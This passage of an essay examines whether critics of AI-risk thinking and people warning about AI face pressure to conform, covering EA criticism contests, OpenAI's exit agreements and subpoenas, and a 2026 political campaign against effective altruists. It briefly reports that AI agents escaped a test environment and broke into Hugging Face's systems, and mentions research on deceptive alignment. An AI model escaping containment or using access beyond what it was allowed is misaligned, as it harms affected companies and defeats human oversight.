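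Rubi recognised that funders have to tell wrong criticisms from criticisms of the paradigm while they are inside the paradigm. Rubi's advice was for critics to make their case as hard to refute as possible and aim it at believers, which puts all the work on the critic. Cremer and Kemp complained that orthodox ideas, such as differential technological development, had won acceptance with almost no peer-reviewed research behind them. A grantmaker worried about this could ask whether she would accept an equally thin argument for the majority view, and could have a specialist grade the methods before seeing the conclusions. One participant thought more funders would help, provided they didn't defer to each other, because several independent rejections are better evidence that someone's work is poor.

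Even if critics prove that there is pressure to agree, funders will still have to reject weak work, and some of it will be criticism. A rejection is therefore poor evidence of suppression unless the critic can show that funders paid for similar work with a more welcome conclusion.

### Prizes for critics

The community has also paid people to criticise it. In June 2022 Lizka Vaintrob of the Centre for Effective Altruism and two colleagues launched the EA Criticism and Red Teaming Contest. ("Red teaming" means looking for the strongest case against a plan.) In *Announcing a contest*, Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad (2022) argued that good criticism is scarce because it is often thankless, and that charities need it more than companies do, since a company that fails its customers eventually runs out of money. They also quoted a talk in which William MacAskill worried about a future where "you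 have to believe certain things" to get funding.

Anyone could enter, anonymously if they liked, and the organisers offered to look for advance funding for critics who couldn't afford to work unpaid. They also said they might award a $100,000 prize for work likely to change the movement's course.

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) ran a narrower contest in 2023 on two questions: how likely AGI was by 2043, and how likely an existential catastrophe from loss of control would be if AGI arrived by 2070.

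| | Criticism and Red Teaming Contest, 2022 | AI Worldviews Contest, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the money | Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund | Open Philanthropy |
| Entries | 341 | 135 |
| Winning entries | 31 | 6 |
| Prize money | $120,000 | $225,000 |
| Judges | 13 at first, ten of them from the movement's organisations, funders or research institutes | Unnamed Open Philanthropy employees |
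| Winners that attacked core assumptions | Four on a strict count, seven on a looser one | All six disputed the funder's view of AI; none disputed its ethics |

Alex Bates won the largest award in 2022, $25,000, for two entries. Bates, who called himself a relative outsider, had rebuilt the model that the charity evaluator GiveWell uses to compare charities, and argued that the model neglected uncertainty. Jennifer Lin won $20,000 for a review of an influential forecast of when transformative AI would arrive. Lukas Gloor won $20,000 for a new approach to population ethics, the study of how to value lives that might or might not come into existence.

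Four of the 31 winners criticised effective altruism as a whole. Tyler Alterman described how a total commitment to doing good had damaged his life, Michael Nielsen wrote a general critique, Abraham Rowe listed criticisms he wanted to read, and a writer called Helen discussed disillusionment. Together they received $12,000, a tenth of the prize money. A looser count includes three more winners: an entry against expected utility theory, in which people weigh outcomes by their probability; an attack on the contest itself; and Gloor's entry, because he thinks people have no general duty to create happy future lives, while total utilitarians think they do. That makes seven winners and $34,000, or 28% of the money. Nobody got the $100,000 prize. Bankman-Fried's money funded the contest, which gave no prize to Sven Rone's warning about him.

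Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger widely read in the community, had predicted something like this. In *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* (2022) he listed 21 assumptions he thought the organisers took for granted, starting with utilitarianism, and strongly disagreed with 13 of them. He thought the announcement invited people to criticise the movement's tactics and strategy but signalled that they should leave its framework alone. He particularly disliked the request for "constructive and action-relevant" entries, because asking people for a solution is a common way to stop them from mentioning a problem. The judges gave him $1,000, though many of them disagreed with him. One of their complaints was that he hadn't made enough concrete recommendations.

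One panellist suggested an innocent explanation for the shortage of fundamental winners. Questioning foundations and producing practical recommendations each take a lot of work, so people rarely manage both in one essay. Another judge, who had read 170 entries, gave further reasons in *What I learned from the criticism contest*. Most critics made the same few points, some of which dated from 2011, and almost all the academics attacked a version of effective altruism that was years out of date. The judge also thought fundamental criticism works slowly, by changing what a reader notices, so that about three years later the reader thinks differently and has forgotten why. That may well be how people change their minds, but an outsider couldn't distinguish it from ignoring the critic. The judge admitted that the judges' own weaknesses were also part of the explanation.

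The contest did best on criticism that can be checked with a spreadsheet. One entry argued that GiveWell had underestimated how much the benefits of deworming children fade over time. A GiveWell researcher agreed, and said that correcting this earlier would have redirected $2–8 million in grants. The entry won $1,000. Its criticism was shallow by the standard of *Doing EA Better*, but an earlier correction would have mattered to the people who received the redirected money.

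In his essay, Nielsen warned about this approach. He used the term "EA judo" for the habit of answering a valid criticism by saying that it only helps effective altruists do more good, and so strengthens the case for effective altruism. Several judges liked the phrase and began using it. A hostile reader might see the $5,000 given to Nielsen as a good example of EA judo.

### What the AI contest bought

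The 2023 results are more impressive because the winners attacked beliefs on which the funder was spending a great deal of money. One of the two $50,000 first prizes went to the essay that used interest rates to challenge the movement's AI forecasts. The other went to Quintin Pope, who argued that human evolution gives no reason to expect AI systems to break free of their makers' control in a sudden leap. David Wheaton won $37,500 for arguing that the chance of deceptive alignment arising by default is below 1%. Bates won again, receiving $25,000 for an essay on how to combine uncertain estimates of AI risk. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft also reported a separate $75,000 award for a forecasting tournament that Open Philanthropy considered the best recent challenge to its views on AI.

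Some members thought the judges had been too easy on the sceptics. In the comments, Mowshowitz stood by an earlier rebuttal of the interest-rate essay and was confused that the judges rated the essay so highly. Zach Stein-Perlman, who had read several of the winners less closely than the judges, called one methodologically doomed and two others very weak evidence even if they were right. He worried that readers would defer to a high-status funder's choices. Open Philanthropy would have picked other winners if it had wanted to please the most worried part of its community.

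Two-thirds of each entry's score depended on how far it changed a judge's beliefs about AI. When a reader asked how much the funder's views had shifted, Schukraft replied that the winners had not moved the judges "a ton". The best available arguments for scepticism may not have been very good, or the judges may have been hard to persuade. To find out which, someone would have to give the same essays to people with no stake in the answer.

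Thorstad had asked for something close to that within days of the contest's launch. He thought Open Philanthropy had strong and unusual views about AI, and that a wider panel would be more credible. He said a foundation offering a scientific prize would ordinarily appoint at most one or two of its own people as judges and fill the other places with leading researchers. It would also, he said, allow at least six months so that people could do original work. Open Philanthropy allowed less than three, and warned that its judges would find it harder to engage with essays longer than 5,000 words.

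Schukraft replied that he too worried about groupthink and expected most entries to come from people who shared the staff's basic worldview. He also saw a danger that the judges would miss an excellent point because its author wrote in an unfamiliar style. But he said the contest was meant to change the staff's minds, and outside judges would find it harder to represent what the staff thought. A user called Larks agreed, arguing that if Open Philanthropy put a social conservative on the panel and an entrant won by appealing to her, the funder would have learned nothing it found convincing.

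Thorstad then raised the central disagreement by asking whether the aim was to find arguments that Open Philanthropy found compelling or arguments that *were* compelling. A company that wants to check its accounts doesn't let its finance department choose the winning audit, however sincere the department is. But Open Philanthropy was going to make the grants whoever sat on the panel, and an argument that didn't persuade its staff would not have changed any of them. Another commenter, David Mathers, pointed out that the funder could promise to act on a more diverse group's judgement, but very few organisations would hand over that much control.

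A cheaper solution would have been to run two panels and publish both lists of winners. Nielsen had suggested that the 2022 contest have a second panel of people strongly opposed to effective altruism. If the lists had matched, the funder's critics would have had much less reason to complain.

Open Philanthropy paid people to argue, in public and mostly under their own names, that it was too worried about AI, though its own staff judged the essays. This is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the critics' case, that the funder treats doubt about AI risk as disloyalty. It is consistent with a weaker version, that the funder welcomes doubts about probabilities but not about the values behind its grants, because nobody could enter an essay about values.

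### Criticism that names people

In *Criticism of Criticism of Criticism* (2022), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argues that powerful people tolerate fundamental criticism better than small objections, the reverse of what critics usually assume. He describes a conference of American psychiatrists with session after session on racism in their profession. He says these psychiatrists will agree with a smile if told that their whole field is racist, but get offended if asked why they prescribe one form of ketamine and not another, because the question implies that they personally are failing their patients.

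Alexander saw the same pattern in effective altruism. A sweeping attack on the movement's approach to development aid had become the sixth most upvoted post in the EA Forum's history, with 389 votes. The criticism that hit a nerve was Nuño Sempere's review of Open Philanthropy's $200 million of grants for criminal justice reform, which he thought had done less good than its grants in global health. People could work out who was responsible, and the argument led to an obvious conclusion about what to stop funding. (Sempere won $5,000 in the 2022 contest.)

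This is a serious problem for anyone who treats hostility to deep criticism as the main sign of a closed community. But it is an odd defence, because Alexander's psychiatrists applaud the criticism and then carry on as before, which is roughly what Cremer says happened when she took her reforms to MacAskill. *Democratising Risk* attacked the field's foundations and also named the people who had laid them. Either could have caused its rough reception, so the paper fits both theories.

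Alexander advised collecting specific failures. Astronomers began to doubt Newton's theory of gravity partly because Mercury's orbit was slightly off, and he thought a hundred complaints like Sempere's might reveal a wider fault in the movement. This could work, as long as somebody is free to say what the complaints have in common.

### Two votes instead of one

The EA Forum has tried to reduce the penalty for disagreeing by changing how readers vote on comments. Under a single-vote system, readers lower a comment's score whether they think it is badly argued or merely dislike its conclusion. LessWrong added a separate vote for agreement in June 2022, and Reinstein (2022), in *"Two-factor" voting*, proposed that the EA Forum copy it. About two months later the forum's team did so for all new comment threads. Only the original vote, on whether a comment is worth reading, affects its visibility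 and its author's karma, so a comment that most readers disagree with can stay near the top.

One user objected that they couldn't imagine strongly disagreeing with a comment and still wanting more people to see it. Others promptly upvoted the objection and marked that they disagreed with it. The user enjoyed the irony but said their own two votes would still match in the vast majority of cases. If most people vote like that, unpopular comments will sink as they did before. Counting the comments with a high score for quality and a negative one for agreement would show whether the change has worked.

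### Arguments among members

Members disagree widely about when AGI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. Even within one funder, Open Philanthropy, the judges' 2023 estimates ranged from about 10% to 45% for the chance of AGI by 2043, and from about 5% to 50% for the chance of an existential catastrophe if AGI came by 2070. Mathers, in the same thread as Thorstad, put the chance that misaligned AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100 at perhaps 1 in 1,000.

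They also disagree about what to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to stop companies from building superintelligence, while the founders of Anthropic, who fear some of the same dangers, started a company to build advanced AI more safely. If Yudkowsky is right, working there is one of the worst things a worried person could do. In an essay that won $5,000 in the 2022 contest, Haydn Belfield used the history of nuclear weapons to warn that well-meaning people working on AGI might convince themselves they were racing an unsafe opponent, and so help create the danger they feared.

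People in the movement also dispute the value of longtermism. The judge who read 170 entries was surprised by how many people wanted to split the movement between longtermists and those who want to help people alive now. Another judge, who was not a consequentialist and whose left-wing politics made them an unlikely ally of longtermists, publicly praised several entries that argued against the philosophy behind longtermism. The community would not have put this person on the panel if it punished every doubt about its main ideas.

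One reply is that people can argue while sharing a worldview, as churches argue about baptism without doubting God. The Open Philanthropy judges' estimates vary widely, but the lowest is 5%, and plenty of informed people outside the community would give a much lower number. Surveys can show how widely members' opinions vary. The best-known quarrels are also between people with reputations and organisations of their own. Yudkowsky can call Anthropic reckless without worrying about his next grant application, which is weak evidence that a new researcher living on six months of funding could do the same.

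## Techno-optimists and the pressure on people who warn of catastrophe

Many people at a safety institute will agree with a researcher who expects AI to cause a catastrophe. The same researcher is a dissenter at a company racing to release its next model, or under a government that wants AI built faster. Some techno-optimists have used their own money and political power against people who warn about AI.

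### The case for speed

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, posted "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" on the firm's website on 16 October 2023. In it, he credits technology and free markets with most human progress. Jones (2023) quotes his belief that the world's population could grow to 50 billion or more and then spread to other planets, a hope similar to Bostrom's.

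Andreessen's moral argument is about people alive today. If AI speeds up medical research, some cures will arrive sooner, and with every year of delay, people die whom those cures would have saved. In a passage quoted in 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”*, he calls such preventable deaths "a form of murder". They are easy to overlook because nobody can name the victims. Few families learn that a cure came a year too late, whereas an official who approves a dangerous drug will hear from the families of the people it harmed.

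Andreessen's word "murder" fits only if he is right about the risk, because a pause that made extinction less likely could save more lives than it lost. Suppose AI would save a million lives a year and a pause lasted five years. The pause would then lead to five million deaths that AI would have prevented, or about 0.06% of the 8.2 billion people now alive. Counting only those people, it would still be worthwhile if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than 0.06 percentage points. If AI would save 20 million lives a year, about a third of all deaths, the threshold rises to roughly 1.2 points. Someone who thinks a pause would make AI no safer, perhaps because China would carry on regardless, should reject it in either case.

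Four months earlier, in *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) had explained why he thought so many people were frightened of AI. He borrowed a story about Prohibition, in which Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it wicked, and bootleggers wanted the ban because they would profit from it. He compared sincere believers in AI risk to the Baptists. He counted as bootleggers both companies that want regulation to keep out competitors and people who earn a living by worrying about AI.

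Andreessen also wrote that AI risk "has developed into a cult". *Why AI may not save the world*, a reply to his essay, points out that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other leading researchers take the danger seriously, and that nobody understands large models well enough to rule it out. Andreessen is right that expensive rules can protect rich companies. But his firm makes money when AI companies grow quickly, so anyone who discounts arguments from interested parties has to discount his too.

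Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the data and defence company Palantir, made the most political version of the case in September 2026. In an essay summarised in The Free Press Journal, he argued that effective altruists are trying to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans. On X he compared the movement to Marxism-Leninism, as Yáñez-Richards reported for the Spanish news agency EFE. He wrote that both claim special knowledge of the future, whether of where history must go or of what will probably happen to humanity. In his account, a small, enlightened group in each movement concludes it must restrict everyone else for their own good.

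Cremer and Kemp had a similar worry, especially about emergency powers. Sankar's objection is weaker against campaigners who ask elected legislatures to pass laws, since that is how ordinary Americans usually exercise control. Leaving the decision to AI companies also gives it to a small group.

### Enemies, doomers and decels

Andreessen's manifesto includes a section on enemies. He wrote that they "are not bad people" but bad ideas, and blamed a sixty-year campaign of demoralisation under names including "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management". The list therefore covers both safety and ethics researchers, who have for years accused each other of focusing on the wrong problems. He also named monopolies, cartels and corruption as enemies, and Fortune (2023) highlighted his attack on the "ivory tower" and its credentialed experts.

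Andreessen's distinction between people and ideas is a good one, but he doesn't keep to it. Only people can commit murder, so a reader who accepts that charge will naturally look for the people responsible. His followers already called them "doomers" if they expected AI to cause a catastrophe, or "decels", short for decelerationists, if they wanted to slow it down. The 404 Media writer, who likes technology and said so, expected to be called a decel for criticising the manifesto.

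"Doomer" is also misleading. A person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% thinks humanity will probably be fine, but the word makes them sound certain of catastrophe and therefore easier to dismiss. The phrase "poor epistemics" can similarly make a disagreement look like a defect of character.

Some techno-optimists dislike this way of arguing. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has founded two AI companies, calls himself a techno-optimist. In *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, he objected to treating people who recognise risks as the enemy, arguing that recognising risks is part of getting the benefits. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had interviewed Andreessen earlier in 2023, published counterarguments to the manifesto, and Andreessen permanently blocked him on Twitter.

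Being blocked is a trivial penalty. It would matter far more if investors turned down founders who worry about AI. Nobody seems to have documented this, and a founder rejected by one firm can try others. But Andreessen Horowitz has not softened its message. Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discussed the manifesto in an episode of their podcast, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, which the firm reissued in January 2026.

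### What AI companies let their staff say

Companies have ordinary reasons to keep employees quiet. A rule against publishing a model's design protects a trade secret, and it applies equally to employees who like the model and those who fear it. A rule against criticising the company is harder to defend as protecting trade secrets, because employees can still praise the company. Even if the motive is purely commercial, outsiders hear only favourable opinions from employees.

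In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company and to keep the promise itself secret. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused anyway. He said the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

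Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had not known about the threat to people's equity and was embarrassed by it. He also said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents that carried Altman's signature and gave OpenAI the power to do so. Within days OpenAI told former staff that they would keep their equity, and released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company.

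The episode is good evidence of pressure to keep quiet, but weak evidence that anyone was pressured to hold a particular belief. OpenAI did not require its staff to think AI was safe, and in 2023 Altman had signed a public statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The agreement would have covered even trivial complaints about the company, but it also covered those that mattered most to outsiders, from people who knew how the company handled dangerous technology.

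In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about AI. Six of them, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, signed anonymously. Companies with a safer reputation also used non-disparagement clauses. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged on LessWrong in July 2024 that some of the company's severance agreements had included them. He said Anthropic was removing the clauses and would not enforce them against anyone with a safety concern.

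OpenAI's next dispute was with outsiders. Nathan Calvin is the general counsel of Encode, a small nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation. In October 2025 he said a sheriff's deputy had come to his door at dinner time with a subpoena from OpenAI. The company wanted, among other things, his private messages about a California AI safety bill. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog called The Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked for a list of everyone his group had talked to about the company's plan to restructure, including journalists and congressional offices.

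OpenAI explained that it wanted to know whether Elon Musk, who was suing it over the restructuring, was behind its critics. Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case. *The Effective Altruism Trojan Horse at Harvard*, an attack on the movement in the conservative student magazine The Harvard Salient, mentions OpenAI's suspicion that The Midas Project was a front for Musk. Encode and The Midas Project both denied taking his money.

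A company in a lawsuit is entitled to ask who is paying for the other side's arguments, but it is harder to see why OpenAI needed messages about a state bill. A subpoena can also hurt a small nonprofit even if a judge later narrows it, because the nonprofit has to hire lawyers and search its files. The pressure fell on groups that opposed OpenAI's business plans and wanted laws to restrain it, and it made no obvious difference whether they expected human extinction.

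Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the subpoenas. He wrote that they didn't "seem great" and that he was possibly risking his whole career by saying so. There is no public sign that OpenAI punished him.

### Leaving in order to speak

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. In a post that received more than 170 million views, he said the two companies were racing to build machines that could improve themselves. According to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, he thought they cared more about beating each other than about safety. Bilal Chughtai, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, left soon afterwards and gave a similar warning, and his colleague Josh Engels announced that he had moved to METR, a nonprofit that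 tests AI systems.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left the company by early October and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to.

None of these people is known to have been forced out for their beliefs. They may have left because they no longer wanted to help build the technology. Robert O'Callahan, a Google chip engineer, gave that reason when he left the company that autumn. But resignations can still be evidence of pressure if people feel they have to leave before they can talk.

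The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks AI companies discourage current staff from discussing existential risk. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, he discusses a set of interviews in which people from AI companies gave their personal views on the subject. Most of the speakers were former employees, which he attributes to this discouragement. He says it comes mostly from workplace culture but sometimes from companies refusing permission, and that it happens especially at Anthropic. He adds that a company using fear of extinction as marketing would hardly stop its own staff from spreading it.

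The imbalance has other possible causes. People who are very worried are more likely to leave, and people who have left have more time for interviews. A company might also want its chief executive to discuss danger in carefully chosen words but prefer its engineers not to discuss it at all. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to ask how many current employees wanted to take part and what their managers told them.

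There is also strong evidence on the other side. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the government to slow the development of AI that automates AI research. In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade at above 10%, according to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. He kept his job. Four days after Coxon's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his own essay calling for a slower pace.

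Hubinger is senior and judged current models to be low-risk, which makes his estimate easier for his employer to accept. A junior engineer who said that Anthropic's next model was too dangerous to release would be a better test of how freely employees can speak. Even so, an Anthropic employee clearly can say that AI may kill everyone. The companies seem to restrict criticism of themselves much more than beliefs about AI.

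### The campaign in Washington

The political attacks began before the resignations. In 2025, Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee* presented Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, as a threat to President Trump's AI plans. An unnamed former Defense Department official accused Matheny of deliberately placing people with a "doomerism worldview" in government. RAND replied that Matheny values a wide range of views and that it did not study AI through the lens of existential threat.

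In September 2026 such complaints became a government campaign. Amodei's essay appeared on a Saturday. Scribner's (2026) Axios article, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reported that by Tuesday the Defense Department had posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, had called the ideology behind AI safety "pretty dystopian". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump and was previously his AI czar, said a "Doomer Industrial Complex" wanted regulation and would handicap America, and Trump called the whole thing a hoax.

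Trump also questioned the loyalty of people who warn about AI. In posts quoted in Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026), he called them revolutionaries for an evil cause and promised that the public would soon learn they were working for people who did not have America's interests at heart. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruists of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to make the military submit.

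The following week a memo about effective altruism circulated inside the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy for Axios and reported on it in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. The memo was written by a political adviser to Trump who does not work for the White House, so later references to a "White House memo" are a little misleading. The adviser claimed that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and ranked shrimp above families and hypothetical future people above the living. A section called "The Anthropic knot" described the ties between the movement, Amodei and his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president.

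The adviser listed many things conservatives dislike, from abortion to veganism, without directly tying them to Amodei. A source close to the administration told Curi and Caputo that Amodei embodied a "globalist approach" at odds with the president's agenda. None of this bears on whether AI is dangerous. The Economist made the same complaint in a leader carried in Hindustan Times, *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, arguing that the critics were attacking the people rather than their arguments. It also wrote that effective altruists reach some odd conclusions and had probably sped up the race they feared by founding new AI companies.

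The philosopher Peter Singer, whose ideas inspired effective altruism, responded to its critics in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Singer, 2026). He cited charities that donors had chosen with help from the evaluator GiveWell, which expects those charities to save more than 340,000 lives. This is a good answer to the claim that effective altruists don't care about living people, but it doesn't show whether they are right about AI.

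Some of the hostility comes from outside Trump's circle. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that the movement's beliefs were crazy and dangerous. Not all of Trump's supporters agree with him. In The Straits Times' *Trump’s tech ties come under bipartisan fire after AI agents go rogue*, his former adviser Steve Bannon complained that officials were too close to the AI companies and called for at least basic regulation.

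The campaign doesn't seem to have changed the public's mind. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and says anti-AI feeling grew during the attacks. The attacks may have had more effect on whether people call themselves effective altruists. Daniela Amodei said in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term. Her statement came before the September campaign, but the attacks give others a new reason to make similar ones. A future survey may find fewer people at AI companies who identify as effective altruists, even if nobody there has changed their opinions.

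### The testing centre and the auditors

Officials also made decisions about jobs and contracts, where people's losses are easier to see. In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal unit that tests advanced AI models, but he lasted only days. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that a department official thanked him and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* says the administration pushed Burns out over his ties to Anthropic. The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House abruptly asked him to resign, and that some officials attributed this to the White House's feud with Anthropic (carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit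 as National-Security Concerns Grow*).

That feud had started over Anthropic's objections to mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, Hegseth gave the company a few days to allow the military unrestricted use of its models. It refused, and he declared it a supply-chain risk, as Brookings' *Does the Anthropic-Pentagon feud mean the end of responsible AI?* recounts. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy could share Anthropic's objections.

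Burns therefore seems more likely to have lost the job because of where he had worked than because of what he believed. He would have been testing his former employer's models, which was a reasonable ground for hesitation, but the department knew where he had worked when it chose him. His case would be much stronger evidence of pressure to share a belief if officials had also rejected candidates who had similar views but no connection to Anthropic.

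His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. In June, officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while the administration carried out a new executive order. The Journal described this as a struggle over who should control testing now that models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI wanted the centre to have more resources, so the industry was not united against it. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that by November the centre still had no permanent director and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. The former officials who described this asked for anonymity to protect people still working there. Whatever the motive, the public now gets less information about dangerous models from the one federal body set up to provide it.

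Trump's allies also want to change who checks AI companies' work. The companies have for years relied partly on nonprofits such as METR that grew out of the effective altruism community. The Washington Post reported on 6 October that Sacks wanted professional auditors to do the job instead, according to World Journal's *川普盟友將提出AI危險警告的倡議聲音 變得邊緣化*, a Chinese-language summary of the article. Sacks had said that METR was too close to Anthropic to be independent. Shortly afterwards, Anthropic announced that it would set up an outside evaluation team with the consulting firm Accenture. Trump then appointed Sacks and Michael to his new task force on AI.

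Sacks has a point about independence, since Paul Christiano, who founded the organisation in which METR began, once shared a home with Dario Amodei. But an auditor paid by Anthropic also has a conflict of interest, and may know less about how an AI system could deceive its testers. It would be fairer to require every evaluator to disclose its funding and personal ties, and then to judge it on the quality of its tests. Excluding all nonprofits would remove some conflicts of interest, but also much of the expertise. Brad Carson, whose group campaigns for AI regulation, told the Post that Trump's allies were trying to smear everyone who wanted meaningful rules.

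### A network or a plot?

The attacks rest partly on the claim that effective altruists secretly organised the wave of alarm in the summer and autumn of 2026. The most detailed version comes from The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper. The Review looked for links to the movement among the people involved in each event after the Hugging Face break-in, and found a great many.

Two nonprofits, Guidelight and Encode, gave organisational support to the *Pacing the Frontier* letter. A leader of Guidelight had worked for Longview Philanthropy, and Encode receives money from Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, published a 91-page investigation of the break-in. Their staff had worked for, studied with, dated or married other people in the movement, and several had accounts on the EA Forum. Coxon resigned two weeks later,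 and Amodei then published his essay.

Shared funders are weak evidence of a plot, because so few funders pay for this work. If the largest funder supports 80 of 100 safety organisations, any three picked at random have about a 51% chance of all taking its money. Shared past employers are also weak evidence, because the field is so small. A forum account is even weaker evidence, since even Carla Zoe Cremer, a critic of the community, has one.

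The method also has no comparison group. According to DataRepublican's *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*, the theory spread on X after Coxon's post as people traced the money behind those calling for a slowdown and kept finding the label "effective altruism". If they had traced the money behind people calling for speed, they would have kept finding other names. Some of the links are also strange. For example, the Stanford Review counts a job at the Roots of Progress Institute as a connection to the movement, though that institute exists to promote technological progress.

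The timing of Coxon's announcement is better evidence. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before his first post. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three accounts shared the post within 15 minutes, including those of Calvin and Kokotajlo. Coxon had clearly prepared his announcement, and some sympathisers probably knew it was coming. People who resign in protest and want publicity often prepare this way. It doesn't follow that the same people arranged the letter, the investigation and Amodei's essay.

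Much of the sequence also has a simpler explanation. OpenAI itself disclosed the break-in, which frightened many people at the same time. Altman and Musk, who had been fighting each other in court, both endorsed Amodei's essay within hours. Plotters would have had to include both of them, or at least predict what they would do. Evidence of a plot would instead be messages assigning roles, payments for particular statements, or a false account of who was behind the statements. The Stanford Review ends by questioning the movement's "ultimate motives" but doesn't say what they are.

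The accusers have a stronger case on government jobs. In 2017 Matheny told an effective altruism audience that government positions were "low-hanging fruit", and that even fairly junior ones carried great influence. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used official records to show how he later brought people into the Biden White House. Some of them, like Matheny, had ties to a nonprofit whose funder was a major investor in Anthropic, and they then pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. Encouraging people to enter public service is normal, and he did it openly, but voters had good reason to want to know about the money, even if everyone involved was sincere.

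The Harvard Salient's complaint is the closest to Cremer's. It says the movement pays recent graduates to recruit students, and that the promise of jobs changes what students say in public, if not what they privately believe. That would be conformity pressure in the strict sense. The magazine didn't survey students before and after they joined, so it can't show whether they were pressured or persuaded, but the effect of job offers is a better question to ask about than people's past romantic relationships.

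Scrutiny of political campaigning should apply to both sides. Leading the Future, a fundraising committee that supports AI development, says it has the backing of executives from Sankar's company, Palantir, and from OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz. Build American AI, a nonprofit linked to the committee, paid for social media posts in favour of American AI. According to The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*, a Russian-language account of a Wired investigation, marketing agencies then offered influencers $5,000 a video to present Chinese AI as a threat, and suggested wording. OpenAI and Palantir both denied funding either group.

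Lorenz and Johnston, in *A Pro-AI Super PAC’s Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, also linked the committee to accounts that mocked its opponents, including one called "Doomers are dumb". That account started posting about AI in October 2025, on the same day as "Jonathan Doomer", a supposed AI sceptic it then argued with. Johnston runs The Midas Project, so he is hardly neutral. The matching dates are only suggestive, as in Coxon's case. Payments for scripted messages do show organised persuasion, and viewers who don't know about the payment can't allow for it. But the payments don't show that Sankar or Andreessen is insincere.

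### How the penalties compare

People who warn about AI have faced some penalties harsher than any that critics of the existential-risk community allege. The organisations behind these penalties also have more formal power than grantmakers, which cannot send a sheriff's deputy to someone's door.

| Pressure | What the target could lose | How well the facts are established | Was it about a belief? |
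|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings to critics of the existential-risk community | Grants, collaborators, goodwill | Critics' own accounts, some anonymous; nobody has named a funder who made a threat | Partly: critics say their conclusions caused it, defenders blame weak work |
| OpenAI's exit agreements | Equity already earned | Company documents; OpenAI withdrew the terms | No: they covered any criticism of the company |
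| OpenAI's subpoenas | Legal costs, private messages | Recipients' accounts; OpenAI defended sending them | Mostly no: they concerned a lawsuit and regulation |
| Removal of Collin Burns | A senior government job | Undisputed, but people disagree about the reason | Unclear: his link to Anthropic is the likelier cause |
| Attacks on effective altruists | Reputation, access to government | Public posts and a leaked memo | Yes, along with politics and money |
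| Moves against nonprofit evaluators | Work and influence over AI companies | Public statements by Sacks | Partly: he objected to their ties |

The comparison is a little unfair to the community's critics, because the pressure they face leaves less evidence. A president's social media posts calling people evil are on record, whereas a grantmaker who doesn't reply to an email leaves no record and may not have meant anything by it. We therefore can't judge which kind of pressure is more common from the fact that pressure in Washington is better documented.

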